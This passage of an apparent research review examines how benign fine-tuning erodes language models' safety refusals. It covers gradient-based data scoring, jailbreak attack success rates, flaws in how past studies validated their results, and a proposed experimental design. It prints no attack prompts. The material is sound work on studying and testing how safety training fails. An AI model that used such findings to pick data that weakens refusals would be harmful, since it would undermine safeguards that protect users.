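### Is safety concentrated in a few sensitive weights?

Guo and colleagues explain the general damage by how refusals depend on the weights. For each block of weights, they take the gradients $g_i$ of the log-probability of 100 refusals and compute

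$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

This matrix estimates the Fisher information, which describes how strongly small weight changes affect the model's output. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, measures the effect in the most sensitive direction. Safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns the recognition of harm into a refusal.

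The loss of refusals may have caused the change in sharpness, instead of resulting from it. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradients of refusals are close to zero, and so is the matrix. Once the model stops refusing, those gradients grow. This wouldn't by itself explain why sharpness increased only in the last layers, so the location of the increase may still be informative.

A second experiment is weaker evidence about where the damage occurred than it seems. Guo and colleagues copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the lost preference for a refusal over a compliant opening returned. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of it. But only a normalisation step and the conversion to token probabilities follow that layer, so copying its output should restore nearly all of the preference wherever the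 damage occurred.

If the last layers matter most, that could help explain why SimpleLoRIF works, since it uses gradients from only the last four blocks. This is only a guess, and LARF and DataShield get good results from the middle layers.

There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning leaves the ability to refuse largely intact. Besides the effect of a refusal phrase at the start of the reply, Guo and colleagues found that training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 were enough. When nearly all data does damage, a short repair like this could help more than ranking the data, though they don't report whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests.

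## How should such a prediction be validated?

Results in this literature conflict partly because each group ran a small experiment with its own models, training settings and judge. A better test would show whether a score predicts safety loss on a new model and dataset, and whether it adds predictive value beyond scores that need less compute. The faults in the existing experiments suggest most of the steps this test needs.

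### Count fine-tuning runs, not examples

The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many models a study fine-tunes, even if it scores a million training examples and asks each model hundreds of questions. Random factors in training, such as the order of the examples, affect all of a model's answers, so asking more questions doesn't average out their effects.

In the Dolly results from He and colleagues, training on their gradient selection gave an average ASR of 53.3% on 520 questions. If the choice of questions were the only source of random variation, one run's ASR would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.533\times 0.467/520}$, or 2.2 points. The standard deviation across the five runs was 17.4 points, about eight times as large.

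*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured this variation with five training runs for each combination of two open models and two datasets. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests after four passes over Dolly, depending only on the random seeds. Many of the differences between scoring methods are no larger than the gap between those two rates.

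A model's replies to the same prompt can also vary because of sampling. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt with a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and that decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These errors partly cancel out when results are averaged over hundreds of questions. He et al. found that repeated sampling changed their results by only about 2 points, far less than new training seeds did. Claims about training data therefore need more training runs, and extra replies help most with claims about particular questions.

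Extra safety-training seeds can't replace extra pretrained models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models from 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 datasets, using two safety-training seeds for each run. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same jailbreak prompts (a correlation of 0.984). The correlation fell to 0.811 for models that shared only their pretraining data. Pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in failure rates, the pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%, although these shares are uncertain.

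Chang and colleagues didn't study benign fine-tuning, but their results suggest that a finding about one chat model could partly reflect peculiarities of its pretraining run. Fine-tuning the same model with more seeds would not reveal this.

### Redraw the selected data

He et al. trained five times on each set of selected examples, which shows how harmful that set is but not how well the selection rule works.

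Suppose a rule picks one set from each of several samples of a dataset, and the true ASR of these sets has a standard deviation of 8 points. Training seeds add a standard deviation of 5.5 points. A researcher who trains five times on one set would report a standard error of $5.5/\sqrt{5}$, or 2.5 points, but the standard error for the rule's average performance is $\sqrt{8^2+5.5^2/5}$, or 8.4 points. Training once on each of five different sets takes the same number of runs and reduces this error to $\sqrt{(8^2+5.5^2)/5}$, or 4.3 points.

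With a dataset as large as Alpaca, a researcher could easily repeat the selection by splitting the data into five pools of about 10,000 examples. For each pool, they would choose new anchors, rank the examples by score and train a model on the highest-scoring ones.

The SafeTulu experiment has a similar limitation, because Reddy and colleagues made only one dataset with each filter. If the four models count as four observations, SimpleLoRIF's average lead of 6.4 points over the LLM judge on the GCG test has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 12.6 points. Even this interval is valid only if the one filtered dataset is typical of what the method would produce.

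### How certain are the original comparisons?

He and colleagues used the same five seeds in every experiment, including the keyword searches, so it is possible to calculate confidence intervals for their main comparisons. For two methods with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, and five runs each, the 95% interval is

$$(\bar a-\bar b)\pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{5}+\frac{s_b^2}{5}}.$$

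With so few runs, the multiplier $t$ for these comparisons is between about 2.4 and 2.6, depending on how unequal the two standard deviations are, instead of the usual 1.96.

On Dolly, the gradient selection led the hidden-state selection by 21.5 points. The standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{17.4^2/5+6.0^2/5}=8.2$ and $t$ is 2.58, so the interval is 21.5 ± 21.2. On Alpaca, the gradient selection beat the maths keywords by 10.2 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{5.5^2/5+10.0^2/5}=5.1$ and $t$ is 2.43, so the interval is 10.2 ± 12.4.

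| Comparison | Difference in ASR, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient minus random, Alpaca | 53.5 | 43 to 64 |
| Gradient minus random, Dolly | 45.1 | 24 to 66 |
| Gradient minus hidden states, Dolly | 21.5 | 0 to 43 |
| Gradient minus maths keywords, Alpaca | 10.2 | −2 to 23 |
| Gradient minus hidden states, Alpaca | −4.5 | −11 to 2 |

The gradient score clearly beats random choice on both datasets. Its advantage over hidden states on Dolly could be anywhere from 0 to 43 points, and it may have no advantage over searching for words like "Calculate".

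These intervals are probably too narrow for the scores and keyword searches, because they reflect variation across training seeds but not in the choice of examples. They also assume that results from different runs roughly follow a bell curve, which five runs are too few to confirm. Publishing the ASR of every run would let other researchers compare runs with the same seed, which might remove some of the noise.

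### Choose the settings before the test

A gradient score has many settings, such as the anchors, the number of tokens and the weights at which to compute gradients. If researchers choose them by looking at the test results, the reported performance will be better than the score would achieve on new data.

The main weakness of the SQSD results is that Wang and colleagues sometimes replaced a starting checkpoint after its scores had failed to predict safety loss. One appendix table marks three of the 12 settings as using a lower-ranked checkpoint. Another table ranks the Llama 2 checkpoints differently, and by that ranking five settings used a lower-ranked one.

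SQSD ordered the five subsets correctly in 10 of the 12 settings, including every setting with a replacement checkpoint. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the checkpoints they rejected. If SQSD had misordered the subsets for all of those, it would have succeeded in only five to seven of the 12 settings without the replacements, which is still far above chance.

Switching can also inflate the top-bottom gap. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, but chance gives their gaps a standard deviation of 14 points, as it would if each of the two ASRs had a standard deviation of 10. If the five gaps were independent, the largest would exceed the true value by about 16 points on average. Checkpoints from one pilot run give overlapping rankings, so the inflation should be smaller. But SQSD's average lead over the reward model was only about 6 points, so even moderate inflation could matter.

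A less serious problem is that some pilot runs used the same dataset that SQSD then ranked. Wang and colleagues also measured sensitivity with questions from CategoricalHarmfulQA, their main test. Similar results on AdvBench and HEx-PHI suggest that reusing the questions did little harm, but those tests used the same chosen checkpoints, so they can't correct for the switching.

To validate a score, researchers should make every choice on one model and dataset, write down the full procedure, and then apply it unchanged to other models, datasets and questions. A failure there counts against the score. Chang and colleagues worked this way, fixing each prediction and how they would interpret the result before running the experiment. They also used half of a model's replies to find the prompts that broke it most often, and the other half to measure how often those prompts worked. Measuring on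 the same replies would have made prompts that succeeded by luck look stronger than they were.

### Keep the judge out of the competition

In the DataShield experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both as a baseline for ranking training data and as the judge of every model's replies. This is circular because the same blind spots affect both the ranking and the judging.

For example, suppose two fine-tuned models each give 40 harmful replies to 100 requests. The first was trained on examples that Llama Guard rated unsafe, and its harmful replies resemble them, so Llama Guard flags 38. The second was trained on examples from another method and its harmful replies are worded more blandly, so Llama Guard flags only 28. The measured ASRs are 38% and 28%, although the models are equally unsafe.

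A bias like this would favour the Llama Guard baseline, so it can't explain why DataShield beat it. The bias matters more for comparing Llama Guard with gradient matching on which finds the most dangerous examples, because the result was close and a different judge might reverse it.

SQSD has a subtler version of the problem. Its main judge was separate from its reward-model baseline, but the reward model's safety ratings helped to choose SQSD's checkpoints. The reward model also comes from the PKU-SafeRLHF project, whose data Wang and colleagues used to train SQSD's safety direction. Because SQSD already used information from the reward model, its lead over that model is not clean evidence that gradients predict better than a classifier. Reddy and colleagues avoided such overlap by using Qwen3 8B as the baseline filter and the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

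Even an independent automatic judge can exaggerate a difference, so people should check a sample of the replies. In Chang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. The measured effect was 0.156 by the human labels and 0.203 by the judge's labels on the same replies. The human estimate was imprecise (0.036 to 0.294), but it confirmed the direction of the effect.

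### Gaps, orders and correlations

The top-bottom gap is easy to understand and matters to anyone choosing the safest data, but it leaves out all the data ranked between the two ends. It also shrinks when fine-tuning on almost any data damages safety.

Checking the order of all five subsets also tests the middle of the ranking, but tiny differences can make a ranking fail. One SQSD ranking of Alpaca for Llama 2 gave ASRs of 30.00%, 1.45%, 2.00%, 0.00% and 0.18%. It failed because two neighbouring pairs were reversed, one by three replies out of 550 and the other by one. Allowing one swap between neighbours would make the test less strict, and a random ranking would still pass only 5 times in 120, compared with once in 120 without the allowance.

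With more subsets, a rank correlation is more informative. Spearman's correlation compares each subset's predicted rank with its observed rank:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$ and $n$ is the number of subsets. If five subsets come out in the right order except that the second and third are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

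Five subsets are far too few to detect a moderate correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3.$$

The formula gives about 29 runs for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for 0.3, with each run on a different subset. It is meant for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations need slightly more runs.

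### Would the score forecast the actual ASR?

A company deciding which fine-tuning jobs to accept needs calibrated forecasts as well as a good ranking. A forecast is calibrated if models with a predicted ASR of 20% answer about 20% of harmful requests on average. A simple test is to compare the average absolute difference between predicted and observed ASRs with the error from predicting the same number every time.

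Wang and colleagues' transfer experiments allow a rough check. When Qwen3-8B was trained on five subsets from its own ranking of Dolly, its ASRs were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. These numbers could be used to forecast the ASRs of other models trained on subsets from the same ranking. The simplest alternative is to predict their average, 24.1%, for every subset.

| Model | Average error with the five forecasts, points | Average error when always predicting 24.1%, points |
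|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The ranking held up on these models, but the forecasts were useful only for Qwen3-14B. They were barely better than a constant prediction for Qwen3-32B and no better for Llama 3.1. Wang and colleagues didn't present SQSD as a forecast, so this isn't a failure of their method. A few test runs on the new model might correct much of the error, since the main thing the forecasts lack seems to be that model's overall level of risk.

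### Does the gradient add anything?

The most useful comparison is between a prediction based on simple features and one that also includes the gradient score. For training run $j$, the fuller prediction could be

$$\text{ASR}_j=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{length}_j+\beta_2\,\text{format}_j+\beta_3\,\text{classifier}_j+\beta_4\,\text{gradient}_j+\text{error}_j,$$

where each feature is an average over the examples in that run. A researcher would fit the formula with and without the gradient term on some models and datasets, then compare the errors on others. If the errors are the same, the gradient score isn't worth its extra compute.

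Each additional feature adds about one run to the sample sizes above. After controlling for three simple features, detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 takes about 32 runs, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 88.

The choice of subsets matters as much as their number. If every subset with a high gradient score consists of long lists, no statistical method can separate the effect of gradient score from the effect of length. Some subsets should differ in gradient score but not in the simple features. For instance, a researcher could take only lists of 100 to 200 tokens with similar classifier scores, split them in half by gradient score, and compare the safety loss after fine-tuning on each half.

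### The linear datamodeling score

Research on data attribution already has a standard test of whether scores predict the effects of training. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models trained on different parts of a dataset. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
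2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test example.
3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs across subsets.
5. Repeat for many test examples and average the correlations.

The paper also gives a confidence interval based on resampling the subsets, which correctly treats subsets rather than training examples as the evidence.

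The drawback of LDS is that it requires many training runs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets, each half the size of the dataset, with three seeds per subset, for a total of 192 runs. Jiao and colleagues left LDS out of their benchmark because they considered hundreds of runs infeasible for larger language models. The number of runs is less of a problem for benign fine-tuning, where a LoRA run on 1,000 examples is short. They also argue that LDS doesn't fully measure how useful a method is in practice, which is a good reason to include a filtering test as well.

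Training noise makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, express the effect as

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise, $R$ is the number of seeds per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the true variance between subsets. (The formula applies to ordinary correlations, which they then convert to rank correlations.)

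Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the two variances are equal, so that $\lambda=1$. With one seed per subset, the measured correlation is 0.35, and detecting it takes about 61 subsets and 61 runs. With five seeds per subset, the measured correlation rises to 0.46, and detecting it takes about 36 subsets but 180 runs. New subsets are therefore a better use of compute than more seeds.

A second seed is still worthwhile because it shows how large the noise is. Vary and colleagues average the variance between seeds, subtract the share that remains in the subset averages from the variance of those averages, and recalculate the correlation. With two seeds in the same example, the averages might have a variance of 37.5, of which 12.5 is noise. The measured correlation is 0.41, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{37.5/25}$ restores the true value of 0.5. In their tests, the two-seed version matched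 the accuracy of the usual five-seed procedure with two to five times fewer runs. Those tests used an image classifier, BERT and GPT-2, so someone should check the correction on chat models before relying on it.

Applying LDS to safety without changes would probably fail, because random halves of a dataset are too similar. Suppose a perfect score for 10,000 examples has a bell-shaped distribution, with a gap of 56 points between the highest and lowest fifths. Random halves would have nearly equal average scores, so their true ASRs would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. If training seeds add 5 points, $\lambda$ is 625, and even with five seeds per subset the measured correlation would be only 0.09. Drawing one subset from each fifth of the ranking would raise it to 0.97 with a single seed per subset. A safety test therefore needs subsets chosen to differ in risk.

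### A concrete design

The following design combines these steps. It saves work mainly by using the same fine-tuned models for every score. For each score, the average over a run's training examples predicts that run's ASR, so adding another baseline takes only a few more runs, and leaving one out is hard to justify.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Development | Qwen3-8B on Dolly, for choosing all settings |
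| Held-out models | Llama 3.1 8B and an open chat model released after the researchers have fixed the settings |
| Held-out datasets | Alpaca and 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, without its safety training data |
| Scores | Answer length, list and maths formatting, BM25, a text encoder, a safety classifier, a hidden-state method with safe examples, and one gradient score |
| Ranking test | For each combination of held-out model and dataset, 1,000 examples from each fifth of each ranking, plus five random subsets |
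| Filtering test | Removal of the riskiest fifth by each score, random removal of a fifth, and no removal |
| Runs | Two per subset in the ranking test and three per dataset in the filtering test |
| Questions | Two sets of about 500 harmful requests that played no part in development |
| Judges | Two classifiers that don't appear among the scores, and human labels for 300 replies |

The two held-out models and two held-out datasets make four combinations that share no model or dataset with the development stage. The new chat model matters most, because researchers have published many results for Llama 3.1 and Alpaca and may have designed their scores around them.

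With seven scores, the ranking test has 40 subsets for each combination, 35 from the rankings and five random. Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 within one combination, after allowing for the six simpler scores, takes about 35 subsets, so 40 is enough. The 160 subsets across all four combinations are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 if the relationship is similar in each. The second run for each subset should use a new seed and newly drawn examples from the same fifth, so that the difference between the runs reflects variation from both the choice of examples and the seed. In the filtering test, each repeat should start from a different random sample of the dataset, with new rankings and a new random removal.

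Researchers should use the same LoRA settings for every run, and choose them during development so that training on random data causes moderate safety loss. The models should also answer some harmless requests and general knowledge questions, to show whether training has damaged anything besides their refusals. Each model should give one reply per question at temperature 0 and several at a normal temperature.

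Before the held-out runs begin, the researchers should publish the predicted ASR for every run and name one main result. A sensible choice is how much the gradient score reduces prediction error compared with the six simpler scores together. The filtering test should mainly compare the gradient filter with the simple filter that did best in development, because choosing the best simple filter after seeing the results would be unfair to the gradient score.

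The ranking test takes 320 short runs and the filtering test 108 longer ones. At 15 minutes per short run and two hours per longer run, including testing, the two tests would take about 300 GPU-hours. Scoring the data with a slow gradient method and running the development stage might add another 100. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the total would be around $1,000, not counting the human labels. SQSD would need extra training runs, which should count as part of its compute.

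If the original team published the subsets and the attack success rate of every run, other researchers could test new scores without training any models. But they could also tune their scores to those results, so the team should keep one combination of model and dataset private for checking later methods.
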